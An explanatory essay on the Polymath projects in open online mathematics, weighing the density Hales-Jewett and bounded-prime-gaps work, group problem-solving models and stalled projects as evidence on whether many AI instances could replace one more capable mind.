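# Massively Collaborative Mathematics as a Test of Whether Many Minds Can Replace One

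## What would show that many minds can replace one?

Massively collaborative mathematics is research in which many people work on one mathematical problem in public, mostly by posting short comments on blogs and wikis. The phrase comes from Timothy Gowers, a British mathematician and Fields medallist, who asked on his blog on 27 January 2009 whether such a thing was possible. He and the physicist Michael Nielsen explained in *Nature* that October that they wanted to attack an unsolved problem while testing a way of working open to anyone in the world; Open Access News excerpted the article in *More on the Polymath project* (2009). The experiment became the first Polymath project, and after six weeks Gowers announced the outline of a new proof, according to *The "Bounded Gaps Between Primes" Polymath Project* (Polymath, 2014), a retrospective by participants in a later project. (The retrospective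 misdates Gowers's post to January 2007.) Other mathematicians have since run similar open projects, with mixed success.

The record of these projects bears on whether a large population of AI researchers could do the work of a single, more capable mind. That depends on how far numbers can substitute for ability, and open mathematics is one of the few places where people have tried that substitution and left a public record. Once an AI system can do the work of a competent researcher, its owner can run many copies of it. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), calculates that another decade of recent trends in hardware, spending and algorithms would multiply effective computing power by ten billion. For each AI instance running today, there could then be more instances than there are people. The report lists large collectives of AI agents as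 one of four routes to superintelligence, which it describes informally as a system more capable than large organizations of humans.

### Gowers's proposal

Gowers asked whether problems that do not naturally split into parts are always best left to one, two or three people. He knew that large groups could handle divisible problems, which split into parts that people can work on without understanding the whole. For example, many mathematicians had shared the work of classifying the finite simple groups, and thousands of idle PCs had searched for new large primes.

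Gowers offered three reasons to hope that they were not. One was luck, since if a problem takes a fortunate idea to solve, somebody is more likely to have it when more people are thinking about the problem. Another was varied knowledge, which included small tricks and half-remembered facts as well as whole fields of mathematics. Nielsen, in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*, commented that many conjectures which come up during research are routine, yet can take days or weeks to settle alone when the right person would need minutes or hours. That person is hard to find, but a public forum lets a mathematician ask everybody at once. Gowers's third reason was that mathematicians have different habits of thought. Some throw out ideas, some criticize them, some work through details, and some are good at making a coherent picture out of a muddle. A big enough group would let each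 of them specialize.

The ground rules followed from this. Comments should be short, half-formed ideas were welcome, and participants should avoid going away for a fortnight and returning with polished work. Anyone who did technical work should report the result as a short statement that others could use without following its proof. The rules reflected Gowers's stated hope that every big idea can be broken down into a sequence of small ones, so that the group solves the problem with "no single individual having to think all that hard". This is a bold empirical claim that could be true of some theorems and false of others.

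Both men also saw reasons for caution. Gowers allowed that a very small number of people might supply most of the ideas. Nielsen pointed to open-source software, where one study had found that the number of contributions that change *l* lines of code falls off roughly as *l* to the power −1.13. One-line changes are therefore the commonest, but the large ones still account for most of the code. (He guessed that the small ones mattered anyway, for momentum and morale.)

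Gowers doubted that many people would share good ideas about a problem as famous as the Riemann hypothesis. Nielsen agreed for the present but thought the barrier was mainly social and would weaken if hiring committees came to value good blog comments. Scientific American's *Project Polymath* gave a different explanation, that experts on an old conjecture already know all the dead ends. Better incentives would open famous problems to mass collaboration if credit is the obstacle, but a crowd would add little, however well rewarded, if the experts have already pooled what they know.

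### Why mathematics makes a good test

In most fields where groups work on hard questions, such as strategy or policy, it is difficult to tell afterwards whether the answer was good. A proof is either correct or not, and specialists usually come to agree which, though agreement can take time and depends on people. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (Martin and Pease, 2013) cites David Hume's remark that a mathematician's confidence in a proof grows each time he runs over it, and grows further when his friends approve.

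Software can now take over part of this checking. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Translating an ordinary proof into such a language, called formalization, is laborious because ordinary proofs leave out much that a trained reader fills in. Martin and Pease give the example of the odd-order theorem, a result in algebra with a 255-page proof. In 2012 Georges Gonthier announced that his team had formalized it in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. The work took six years and came to about 170,000 lines, with some 15,000 definitions and 4,200 theorems.

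Many later projects, including large ones in Lean, another proof assistant, have divided such work among many people using a blueprint. The blueprint splits a proof into small linked statements that different people can formalize. A volunteer proves one statement from the statements it depends on, and the proof assistant checks the result, so nobody has to know or trust the volunteer. This makes the proof a divisible problem, but somebody must understand it well enough to draw up the blueprint.

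The other advantage of mathematics is the written record. Published papers leave out the mistakes and dead ends that came before the finished argument. Polymath logs contain them, with names and dates, so researchers can count the different kinds of contribution. Gowers suggested that the first project might be the first fully documented account of how mathematicians solved a serious research problem. Martin and Pease studied the 174 comments in a "mini-polymath", an online session in which volunteers solve a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Only 24% of the comments formed part of the development of the final proof. Another 33% were examples, and the rest included conjectures and remarks that kept the conversation friendly. The comments that didn't form part of the proof's development were not necessarily useless, since an example that leads nowhere can still guide somebody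 else.

The logs also have gaps, because they contain only what people posted, which may leave out an afternoon of private work or an email. Each idea appears under the name of whoever posted it first, even if two others were about to post it. There is no control group in which the best participant worked on the same problem alone, for the same number of weeks and without the blog.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

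People who say that a crowd "worked" may mean that it was faster than its best member would have been alone. Showing this requires a comparison of times, or at least a believable estimate of how long the best member would have taken. Research mathematics rarely provides either, because a problem can be solved for the first time only once. The dates in a log help somewhat, since they show whether pieces of work were done in parallel or in sequence. Extra workers do not speed up a serial step, which cannot begin until an earlier step is finished. Even some tasks that look easy to share gain little from extra workers. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the example of finding a fact on the internet: one person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel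 would be only a bit quicker than one.

A stronger claim is that the crowd solved something that no member could have solved alone. A log in which five people supply five steps doesn't establish this, because one of the five might have found all the steps given another month. Better evidence would be a step that the others had tried and failed to find, supplied by somebody who plainly could not have done the rest. Such gains have been hard to find in the laboratory. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* reports two experiments in which groups and individuals tried to infer a hidden rule from evidence. In the first, very few of the hypotheses that emerged only in the group were correct. In the second, which allowed more time, the groups performed at the level of the best individuals. Short experiments with small groups are a weak guide to months of work by mathematicians, but given these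 results, the burden of proof is on whoever claims that a crowd surpassed all its members.

The most important claim for the AI question is that a crowd can make up for the absence of an exceptional member. Evidence for it has to come from a crowd that solved a problem that normally takes such a person, and that did not have one or at least did not lean on one. A success with Gowers taking part is not enough by itself, nor is one with Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at UCLA who took part in the project on gaps between primes. In these cases, one has to check the log to see who supplied the decisive idea, meaning the step without which the known approaches do not reach a solution. Failures are also informative if interpreted with care. Polymath reports that several projects stalled when promising ideas met obstacles and attention fell below a critical mass, and it is hard to tell afterwards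 whether such a project lacked an idea or lacked people. It is much clearer evidence against the claim if a large and active crowd fails to solve a problem and one person later solves it.

Bostrom's book supplies terms for comparing many minds with one. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Present-day firms don't qualify, because Bostrom reserves the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than current human groups, as AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* points out. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom expected collectives to do best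 on tasks that divide into parallel parts. He thought there might also be problems that a quality superintelligence could solve but a loosely organized collective could not, unless the collective first made itself smarter. These problems would either have many interdependent parts and no separately verifiable steps, or call for a new kind of understanding.

### Two models of a group

Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon worked out how much better a small group should do at puzzles simply because it has more people. *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (Lorge and Solomon, 1955) reexamined an experiment that Marjorie Shaw had published in 1932. Shaw gave three puzzles about moving people or discs under constraints to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. The groups succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts and the individuals in 5 of 63. Shaw credited the discussion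 inside the groups. Lorge and Solomon asked whether ability alone could account for the gap.

In their simplest model the members might as well sit in separate rooms. The group succeeds if at least one member can solve the whole problem. If each has probability p of doing so, and there are n members, then all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the group succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

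Three of 21 individuals solved the puzzle about jealous husbands crossing a river. From that rate, the model predicts that 46% of groups of four would solve it, and 3 of Shaw's 5 groups did. It predicts 33% for the disc puzzle, which 2 of 5 groups solved. With so few groups, neither difference means much. The model does fail on the remaining puzzle, which three groups solved but no individual did.

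This is Gowers's argument from luck, and Bostrom also uses it to illustrate a collective superintelligence. He imagines a planet with Earth's technology and a million times its population. If a Newton or an Einstein appears once in every ten billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. Such a planet would be formidable, but it would still rely on exceptional people, of whom it would have a great many.

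Lorge and Solomon's other approach lets members pool partial successes. Suppose the problem has k stages, and that once any member clears a stage, everyone can build on it. Suppose also that the stages are independent and equally hard. A person who solves the whole problem with probability p must then clear each stage with probability p^(1/k). The group clears a given stage with probability 1 − (1 − p^(1/k))^n, and it has to do so k times:

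[1 − (1 − p^(1/k))^n]^k.

If one person has a 1% chance of solving a problem, ten people working separately have about a 10% chance that at least one of them solves it (1 − 0.99^10). Suppose the problem has two stages, each person has a 10% chance at each stage, and the group shares any solution to the first. The group then has about a 65% chance of clearing each stage (1 − 0.9^10) and about a 42% chance of clearing both (0.65^2). Without sharing, it would take 55 people to do as well. The group improves its chances without any member becoming more capable, and in many of the successful cases no single member could have solved the whole problem.

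Lorge and Solomon conceded that their assumption of equal stages might be unrealistic, and the result depends heavily on it. The table keeps the two stages but divides the difficulty between them in different ways.

| One member's chance at each stage | One member alone | Ten members, sharing | A hundred members, sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 1% | 42% | over 99% |
| 50% and 2% | 1% | 18% | 87% |
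| 100% and 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 100% and 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Sharing helps less as the difficulty becomes concentrated in one stage. In the third row, ten members who share do no better than ten who never communicate. In the last row, every member lacks the same idea, so the group clears that stage with probability 1 − (1 − 0)^n, which is zero for every n.

Real cases are less clear-cut, because nobody knows beforehand whether the idea is missing. Suppose there is a nine-in-ten chance that a problem needs an idea unfamiliar to everyone in the group, and that otherwise each member working alone has a one-in-ten chance of solving it. Each member's overall chance is still 1%, as before, but ten of them working separately now succeed about 6.5% of the time instead of 10%, and adding more members can never raise their chance above 10%. The formulas also treat each member's failure as independent,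 but people who have read the same papers and learned the same methods tend to fail together.

The models also leave out the effort of reading what others have written, and they assume that the group recognizes a correct step when it sees one, which is reasonable for a river-crossing puzzle but less so for a half-formed idea in a long comment thread. Nor does fixed ability easily explain Shaw's data, in which two of the five groups solved all three puzzles and two solved none, while no individual solved more than one. Lorge and Solomon suggested that groups might learn more than individuals do from one puzzle to the next. Their formulas are most useful as a baseline for judging real groups, which is how Hoppe used them in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*. A group's advantage over individuals is evidence of a benefit from working together only if it exceeds what the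 group's size alone would predict.

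## Which theorems did open crowds prove, and how?

Research mathematics has no baseline like Lorge and Solomon's, because nobody knows how likely a given mathematician was to prove a new theorem alone. The next best approach is to trace who contributed what through the record of a successful project. Polymath1 and Polymath8 suit this best because both produced substantial theorems, and participants and outsiders have written about them at length.

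### Polymath1: noughts and crosses in many dimensions

For the first project, Gowers chose the density Hales-Jewett theorem, which concerns how many squares one has to remove from a many-dimensional noughts and crosses board so that neither player can win. An ordinary board has nine squares, each with two coordinates that can be 1, 2 or 3. A board with n dimensions has 3^n squares, each labelled by a string of n such digits. On the ordinary board, removing the three squares on a diagonal is enough, as Rehmeyer explains in *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* (2010). As the number of dimensions grows, the share of squares that one has to remove approaches 100%.

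The theorem concerns only combinatorial lines. Each comes from a string with at least one wildcard, where every wildcard is replaced with 1, then with 2, then with 3. The string 2\*\* gives 211, 222 and 233. On the ordinary board this rule allows the rows, the columns and only one of the two diagonals. The full theorem covers boards with any number of squares, k, to a side. For every k and every share δ greater than zero, there is a number of dimensions beyond which any set with at least a share δ of the squares contains a complete combinatorial line. Project participants found that on boards with three squares to a side, in one to six dimensions, the largest sets without such a line have 2, 6, 18, 52, 150 and 450 squares, so their share of the board falls only from 67% to 62%.

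The numbers 211, 222 and 233 go up by 11 each time. The strings of any combinatorial line likewise form an arithmetic progression when read as numbers. The theorem therefore implies Szemerédi's theorem, a central result of combinatorics, which says that for any length k and any share δ, a set containing a share δ of the numbers from 1 to N must include an arithmetic progression of length k once N is large enough. Healthy Algorithms' *Gowers’s Polymath Experiment* (2009) quotes Tao giving this as a reason to work on the problem. Szemerédi's theorem had been a key tool in his proof with Ben Green that the primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions.

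Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had already proved the density Hales-Jewett theorem in 1991 using ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave on average over long periods. Polymath (2009) points out in *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* that their method could not show, even in principle, how many dimensions were enough, because it relies on the Axiom of Choice. Gowers wanted an elementary proof, meaning one that uses only finite counting arguments. He was fairly sure that one existed because mathematicians had found such proofs for closely related theorems. The group therefore started with a theorem it knew was true and arguments that had worked on similar ones, which made it less likely that the proof needed an idea unfamiliar to all of its members.

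Gowers also set a modest target. He proposed one approach to the case k = 3, and the project would count as a success if it either made the approach work or explained why it failed. Even so, *The Polymath project* (Nielsen, 2009) reports that he put the chances of success at "substantially less than 100%". He wanted to adapt the triangle removal lemma. Under this lemma, a network with relatively few triangles can be made triangle-free by deleting relatively few connections. Mathematicians had used it to prove a simpler, related theorem, but the network that encodes combinatorial lines has too few connections for the standard lemma to apply.

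The discussion opened on 1 February 2009. According to a Mathematical Association of America news item (MAA, 2009), the first people to reply were József Solymosi of the University of British Columbia, Arizona high school teacher Jason Dyer, and Tao. About 14 people made nearly 300 substantive comments in the first week, by the rough count in Nielsen's *update on the polymath project*.

Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we’re free to make up conventions*, studied the project's web pages as a sociologist. He found that the participants soon outgrew a single thread and began to label separate lines of discussion. Gowers then divided the work between posts on his blog and Tao's, and each new thread received its own block of comment numbers. Anyone could take part, but Gowers and Tao, both Fields medallists, posted frequent summaries and assessments that in Barany's view strongly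 shaped what the others worked on.

Barany also quotes a comment that Gowers left on 24 February: "Got it! Details below in an hour's time (after my lecture)." Barany is discussing how participants used comment numbers to announce posts in advance, and he does not explain what Gowers had found. The comment still shows that one person had a complete idea before anyone else could see it. Participants also had to think hard. Ryan O'Donnell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, told Rehmeyer that he spent four or five hours a day thinking just to produce a small idea or question. Gowers, who had hoped that nobody would need to think very hard, said afterwards that he was not sure he believed in the "super-brain" any more.

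### How the proof works

The group ended up with a different approach from the one Gowers had proposed. Suppose a set A fills a share δ of the board for k = 3 and contains no combinatorial line. For any string z with at least one 3, changing all the 3s to 1s gives a second string, and changing them all to 2s gives a third. These three strings form a combinatorial line, so if the second and third are both in A, z cannot be.

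Many such strings z exist because of the theorem's easy case, k = 2, which is closely related to a result about nested sets that Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928. A therefore misses a sizeable region of the board and must be denser than average somewhere in the rest. The missed region has a simple description, because whether z belongs to it depends only on the two strings produced by changing all the 3s in z to 1s or all of them to 2s. The group showed that such simple regions break up almost entirely into smaller boards of the original kind. On at least one of these boards, A fills a share of at least δ + c, where c is a positive number that depends only on δ.

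If A has no line on the smaller board, the argument repeats there. The share can never exceed 1, so a line must appear within a limited number of rounds. The original board must be big enough to allow for every round, which makes the resulting bound enormous. For k = 3, Polymath's paper shows that the number of dimensions needed is at most a tower of 2s (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height is proportional to 1/δ². A tower of height four equals 65,536, and one of height five has 19,729 digits.

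On 10 March, less than six weeks after the start, Gowers announced that the problem was probably solved. The argument also extended easily from k = 3 to every k. This surprised the participants, because in earlier proofs of Szemerédi's theorem, progressions longer than three had been much harder to handle. They took until October to turn the outline into a paper.

It is hard to say who supplied the main steps, because the paper appeared under the pseudonym D. H. J. Polymath and neither Rehmeyer nor Barany credits the central step to one person. Gowers contributed the problem and the opening approach. Boris Bukh of Cambridge made important early contributions but stopped after a few days, partly because he felt he was duplicating other people's efforts. One part of the argument drew partly on ergodic methods, so the older proof was useful even to people who were trying to avoid it. Tim Austin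 then used ideas from the blog to produce a new ergodic proof on his own.

Accounts of the project's size vary because they count different things. Nielsen counted 23 people credited with notable mathematical contributions in the project's timeline, while Rehmeyer puts the number of commenters at 27. Scientific American reports that just six people, all professional mathematicians, did most of the work. Gowers had expected dozens of people, but according to a blog post that Nielsen quotes, he ended up with "a handful, all of whom I knew personally". The collaboration was therefore not massive by his own standard. Its speed still impressed him, and he said that it was to ordinary research as driving a car is to pushing one. A mathematician working alone may spend weeks on a calculation before seeing why it had to fail, whereas on the blog somebody else often saw the reason at once. This is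 good evidence that the group was faster than its members would have been alone, but much weaker evidence that a crowd can do without exceptional members, because this one had at least two.

### Polymath8: gaps between primes

The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly two, like 11 and 13. Number theorists approach it through a quantity called H1, the smallest gap between consecutive primes that occurs infinitely often:

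H1 = lim inf (p_(n+1) − p_n),

where p_n is the nth prime. The conjecture is that H1 = 2. Until 2013 nobody had proved that H1 was finite at all, so for all anyone could show, even the smallest gaps might have grown without limit. That May, Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the area for over a decade, proved that H1 is at most 70,000,000.

Zhang's proof uses admissible tuples. A k-tuple is a list of k increasing whole numbers, and it is admissible if, for every prime p, its numbers miss at least one possible remainder on division by p. For example, (0, 2, 6) is admissible, but (0, 2, 4) is not, because its numbers leave all three possible remainders on division by 3. One of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is therefore always a multiple of 3, so all three can be prime only when n = 3. Zhang showed that if k is large enough, then for any admissible k-tuple there are infinitely many n for which adding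 n to every number in the tuple gives at least two primes. These primes differ by at most the tuple's width, which is the difference between its first and last numbers. His argument needed k = 3,500,000, and he had an admissible tuple of that length with a width below 70,000,000, so infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70,000,000. Lowering that bound requires a smaller k or a narrower tuple.

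Zhang had not tried to make his figure small, and others soon lowered it. Mark Lewko remarked on a mathematics website that replacing one crude estimate gave 63,374,611. Tim Trudgian reached 59,874,594 in a short preprint, and at the end of May Scott Morrison posted 59,470,640 on a blog, where several mathematicians joined in the comments. Tao did a quick calculation that suggested 58,885,998. He tried to go back to his own research but found it hard to stay away from a problem on which ten minutes' work might briefly give him a world record. The participants then agreed to treat Morrison's post as the start of Polymath8.

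By mid-June the work had separated into five groups. Tao, in Polymath's retrospective, compares them to a factory production line.

| Group | What it worked on | Who used the result |
|---|---|---|
| Type I and Type II estimates | Two of the three kinds of estimate in Zhang's study of how evenly primes spread among remainders | Combinatorics group |
| Type III estimates | The third kind, which drew on deeper results from algebraic geometry | Combinatorics group |
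| Combinatorics | Merging the estimates into one statement about the distribution of primes | Sieve group |
| Sieve | Turning that statement into the smallest workable k | Tuples group |
| Tuples | Finding the narrowest admissible tuple of length k, whose width is the new bound on H1 | |

The combinatorics group would turn an improved Type I estimate, for example, into a stronger statement about primes. The sieve group then used that statement to get a smaller k, and the tuples group used the smaller k to get a new bound on H1. For several weeks the bound fell almost daily. In one case, participants noticed that they could choose a better function in the sieve, which alone brought k down to 34,429 and the bound on H1 to about 390,000. Someone in the crowd pointed out that other mathematicians had already solved the same optimization problem. Participants later automated much of this process,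 using a few lines of code to turn new estimates into a k and an online database to find the best known width for each k.

By the end of June, the Type II and Type III estimates were so good that improving them further would hardly have helped, so progress had to come from the Type I estimates, which lagged behind. In the tuples group, k became so small that the computational methods were no longer needed. This slightly disappointed Wouter Castryck, who had joined the group for the programming challenge.

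This arrangement let people help without mastering the whole argument. Andrew Sutherland of MIT worked mainly outside analytic number theory, but he saw that the search for narrow tuples suited the kind of algorithm he knew. Specialists also contributed results they might otherwise have kept to themselves. Four of them, Étienne Fouvry, Emmanuel Kowalski, Philippe Michel and Paul Nelson, gave the project a simpler and stronger treatment of the Type III estimates. Michel wrote that without an open project they would never have dared to publish such a technical improvement and would probably have forgotten about it.

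After about three months the bound settled at 4,680, with k = 632. The participants' draft paper was 163 pages long, about three times the length of Zhang's, and Tao observed that nobody had needed to absorb all of it during the research. Kowalski then checked all of the draft line by line, recalculated every numerical constant and found one minor mathematical mistake, though the referees later found a few more. He thought people could seriously doubt the correctness of a paper of this length and style without a strong guiding hand like Tao's.

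### What Zhang and Maynard did alone

James Maynard was a graduate student working on closely related questions when Zhang announced his result. He read several of the project's posts while studying Zhang's proof, but he stayed out of the project and tried to avoid competing with it. When he went back to ideas he'd had months earlier for modifying the sieve, he saw how to get past the obstacle that had stopped him. He announced his result in October 2013, while the Polymath participants were proofreading their paper. It lowered the bound on H1 to 700, and almost immediately to 600.

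Maynard's method was also simpler and more general. He used it to prove that clusters of any given number of primes, not just pairs, occur infinitely often within a bounded distance. It did not need the new estimates for the distribution of primes, which had been the hardest part of Zhang's proof and had taken much of the project's effort.

Tao, a core contributor to the project, had independently begun to reach similar conclusions, although without Maynard's exact figures. The project might therefore have found the idea even if Maynard had never written his paper. However, this gives little support to the claim that many contributors can replace individual ability, because Tao is himself an exceptionally able mathematician.

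Maynard then joined the others for a second phase, Polymath8b. The participants first made his computer code faster and ran it on more powerful machines, which cut the bound from 600 to 300. With further refinements they reached 246 by May 2014. Maynard had also shown that H1 is at most 12 if an unproved conjecture about how evenly the primes are distributed is true. To improve this bound, the group had to raise a number that measures the efficiency of the sieve above 2. Over several weeks they raised it from 1.845 to 1.937 and then to 1.951. They then stumbled on what they called the epsilon trick, which allowed a slightly wider class of functions in the sieve with a small loss elsewhere, and the number rose to 2.018. This gave a bound of 8, and later 6, assuming a stronger form of the conjecture. Sieve methods of this kind cannot give a bound below 6.

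| Date | Bound on H1 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | 70,000,000 | Zhang |
| Late May 2013 | 59,470,640 | Morrison, after Lewko and Trudgian |
| June 2013 | about 390,000, then below 7,000 | Polymath8 |
| Summer 2013 | 4,680 | Polymath8 |
| October 2013 | 700, quickly revised to 600 | Maynard |
| May 2014 | 246 | Polymath8b, including Maynard |

The crowd made most of the numerical improvement, reducing Zhang's bound by a factor of about 15,000 and Maynard's by less than 2.5, but the size of a reduction is a poor measure of its difficulty. Zhang proved the first finite bound, and the project could begin only after that. Maynard then bypassed most of the first phase. According to Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, the bound of 246 does not use the new estimates. It relies on the Bombieri-Vinogradov theorem, which dates from the 1960s.

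The estimates also improved Maynard's bound on the length of an interval that contains m + 1 primes infinitely often. His bound grows roughly like e^(4m), and the project reduced the 4 to about 3.82. Kowalski agreed with a French colleague that, without the project, many small improvements to Zhang's proof would have appeared much more slowly, or not at all once Maynard had published. Polymath8 shows that an organized crowd can get a great deal out of a new method in a few months. With the epsilon trick, the crowd even got past an obstacle that had held it up for weeks, although its members included both Tao and Maynard. The two ideas that made this progress possible, however, came from individuals outside the project.

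### Two later projects

Polymath14 was much smaller and took less than a week to find its proof. In December 2017 Apoorva Khare and Tao asked on Tao's blog whether a group in which the order of multiplication matters can have a homogeneous length function. A group is a system whose elements one can multiply and invert. A homogeneous length function gives every element except the identity a positive length, makes xy at most as long as x and y together, and makes x^n exactly n times as long as x. Participants concentrated on the commutator xyx⁻¹y⁻¹, which equals the identity exactly when xy = yx, and found smaller and smaller upper limits for its length. Siddhartha Gadgil had a computer search for better limits, and others found a general trick in its output. They then proved that the length must be zero, so x and y must commute and no such group has a homogeneous length function. Gadgil, Khare,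 Tao, Tobias Fritz, Pace Nielsen and Lior Silberman wrote the paper. Nobody had known the answer, so in this respect the project was a harder test than Polymath1, though the proof is short and Tao again took part.

Polymath15, which Tao proposed in January 2018, was more like the work on prime gaps. It sought a better upper bound on the de Bruijn-Newman constant Λ. To define Λ, one takes a function whose zeros correspond to those of the Riemann zeta function and lets it evolve the way heat spreads through a material. Λ is the time from which all the zeros are real. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when Λ is at most 0, and Brad Rodgers and Tao had just shown that Λ is at least 0. The best upper bound was about 1/2. Tao worked with a small group, in which Rudolph Dwars and Kalpesh Muchhal wrote and ran much of the code. They used the fact that if every zero at time t lies within a distance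 y of the real line, then Λ is at most t + y²/2. Using both theory and computation, they proved that this condition holds for t = 0.2 and y = 0.2, so Λ is at most 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22. They released their paper in April 2019.

### What the successes shared, and what came later

Sutherland thought that Polymath8 had succeeded because its problem was famous, a single number measured its progress, the work split into fairly independent parts, and its leader had an overview of the whole project. Polymath15 also had computing work and a number that measured progress. But Polymath1 had no such number for its main theorem, and Gowers had deliberately avoided a problem that divided easily. All four projects had a question precise enough for everyone to agree when it was settled, and at least one leading mathematician who worked on it almost continuously. All but Polymath14 also started from an existing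 theorem or bound, and from methods that experts had reason to think would help.

The published bounds have since improved, though not through further Polymath projects. David Platt and Tim Trudgian lowered Polymath15's upper bound on Λ to 0.2 by checking the Riemann hypothesis further by computer and combining this with the project's results.

Other mathematicians have built on Polymath1 more extensively. *A simple proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (2012) follows the project's argument but shortens it considerably. *Reasonable Bounds for Combinatorial Lines of Length Three* (2024) improved the bound for k = 3. The project's bound was a tower of exponentials that gets taller as δ shrinks. The new one has only about four levels, however small δ is, according to the description in *On Approximability of Satisfiable k-CSPs* (2024), though *The Lens of Abelian Embeddings* (2026) states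 a version with five. For larger k, the project's bound moves up to a faster-growing type of function each time k increases by one. In the preprint *Hales-Jewett numbers revisited* (2026), Shelah claims to prove that a single type is enough for every k. He wrote the paper alone, with AI help in typing up his handwriting and proofreading.

The bound of 246 for prime gaps stood for twelve years. At the end of August 2026 Julia Stadlmann published a proof of 240, after about two years of combining earlier techniques, according to Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026). It was the smallest possible improvement, because 246 and 240 are the widths of the narrowest admissible tuples of length 50 and 49. Within three days researchers at the company Axiom Math had reached 212 by putting her ideas into an automated theorem-proving system.

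Anthropic then announced a bound of 188, and OpenAI announced 186. Su Weijie, the OpenAI researcher responsible for the 186 bound, told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186*, that he had started on 15 August with an internal version of the company's GPT-6 Astra. He did not consider the result a major breakthrough, because it still uses the sieve that Maynard and Tao developed, and he expected others to beat it soon. By October, *Clusters of primes revisited* (2026) was citing half a dozen papers from that year on gaps between primes.

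## What happened when an open project had no known route to a solution?

The Polymath wiki lists sixteen numbered projects, including Polymath1, 8, 14 and 15. Several of the others took on conjectures for which nobody had a promising plan. The problems and dates in the table come from the wiki. The last column adds the main advances by other people, nearly all of which came later.

| No. | Problem | Started | What the project achieved | Main advance by others |
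|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elementary proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem | Feb 2009 | Proof | Shorter proof, better bounds |
| 2 | Whether "explicitly defined" Banach spaces must contain one of the classical ones | Feb 2009 | No result listed | – |
| 3 | Polynomial Hirsch conjecture, on routes between the corners of many-dimensional solids | Sept 2010 | No result listed | – |
| 4 | Finding large primes without random choices | Aug 2009 | Partial result | Chen and four others, 2023 (partial) |
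| 5 | Erdős discrepancy problem | Jan 2010 | Reduction to a special case | Tao, 2015 (solved) |
| 6 | Better bounds for Roth's theorem | Proposed Feb 2011 | No result listed | Bloom and Sisask, 2020; Kelley and Meka, 2023 |
| 7 | Hot spots conjecture for acute triangles | June 2012 | No full proof | Judge and Mondal, 2018 (solved) |
| 8 | Gaps between primes | June 2013 | Bound of 246 | Stadlmann, then AI companies, 2026 |
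| 9 | Complexity bounds from Borel determinacy | Nov 2013 | No result listed | – |
| 10 | Sunflower lemma | Nov 2015 | No comparable new bound | Alweiss, Lovett, Wu and Zhang, 2019 (far better bound) |
| 11 | Union-closed sets conjecture | Jan 2016 | No proof | Gilmer, 2022 (weaker form) |
| 12 | Rota's basis conjecture | Proposed Feb 2017 | No proof | Pokrovskiy, 2020 (approximate form) |
| 13 | Intransitive dice | Proposed Apr 2017 | Main conjecture for one model | Sah and Sawhney, 2023 (another model) |
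| 14 | Homogeneous length functions on groups | Dec 2017 | Solved in under a week | – |
| 15 | De Bruijn-Newman constant | Jan 2018 | Bound of 0.22 | Platt and Trudgian (0.2) |
| 16 | Simpler proof that the plane needs at least five colours | Apr 2018 | Smaller examples | De Grey, 2018 (original proof) |

A problem marked with a dash in the table may no longer be open. AI systems have already beaten Polymath8's bound, and the list of open problems may be shrinking quickly. On 12 August 2026, Gowers noted for readers in "the distant future (a month from now, say)" that OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems a few days earlier. People made all the later advances on the table's stalled projects, from 2015 to 2023, without help from AI systems like these.

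### The discrepancy problem

Around 1932 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how evenly one can balance an infinite sequence x_1, x_2, x_3, … in which every term is +1 or −1. Choose a step d and add the terms in positions d, 2d, 3d and so on up to nd. The discrepancy is the largest size that any such sum reaches:

D = sup |x_d + x_2d + … + x_nd|, over all n and d.

Erdős conjectured that D is infinite for every sequence.

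Short sequences can stay balanced. Gowers (2015), in *Erdős and Arithmetic Progressions*, a survey that he wrote before the problem was solved, gives this one with discrepancy 1:

1, −1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1.

With d = 1, the running totals are 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1. With d = 3, which uses only the third, sixth and ninth terms, they are −1, 0, −1. No twelfth term keeps both totals between −1 and 1, because +1 would raise the d = 1 total to 2 and −1 would lower the d = 3 total to −2.

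No other sequence of twelve terms does better. If the discrepancy is 1, every total of an even number of terms must be 0. The terms in positions d and 2d must therefore have opposite signs, as must those in positions 3d and 4d, and so on. If x_1 = 1, then x_2 = −1, x_4 = 1, x_3 = −1, x_6 = 1 and x_12 = −1. With d = 3, x_9 and x_12 must have opposite signs, so x_9 = 1. But with d = 1, x_5 must be the opposite of x_6, and x_9 the opposite of x_10. This gives x_5 = −1, so x_10 = 1 and x_9 = −1, which is a contradiction. Starting with x_1 = −1 reverses every sign and leads to the same contradiction.

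Sequences with discrepancy 2 can be much longer. Polymath5 participants found many with 1,124 terms. According to Quanta Magazine's *A Magical Answer to an 80-Year-Old Puzzle* (2015), Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa proved by computer in 2014 that the maximum is 1,160, with output about the size of Wikipedia. Gowers thought these long sequences helped explain why the problem was hard. A proof must show that the discrepancy eventually exceeds every bound, without also implying the false claim that a thousand terms are enough to reach 3.

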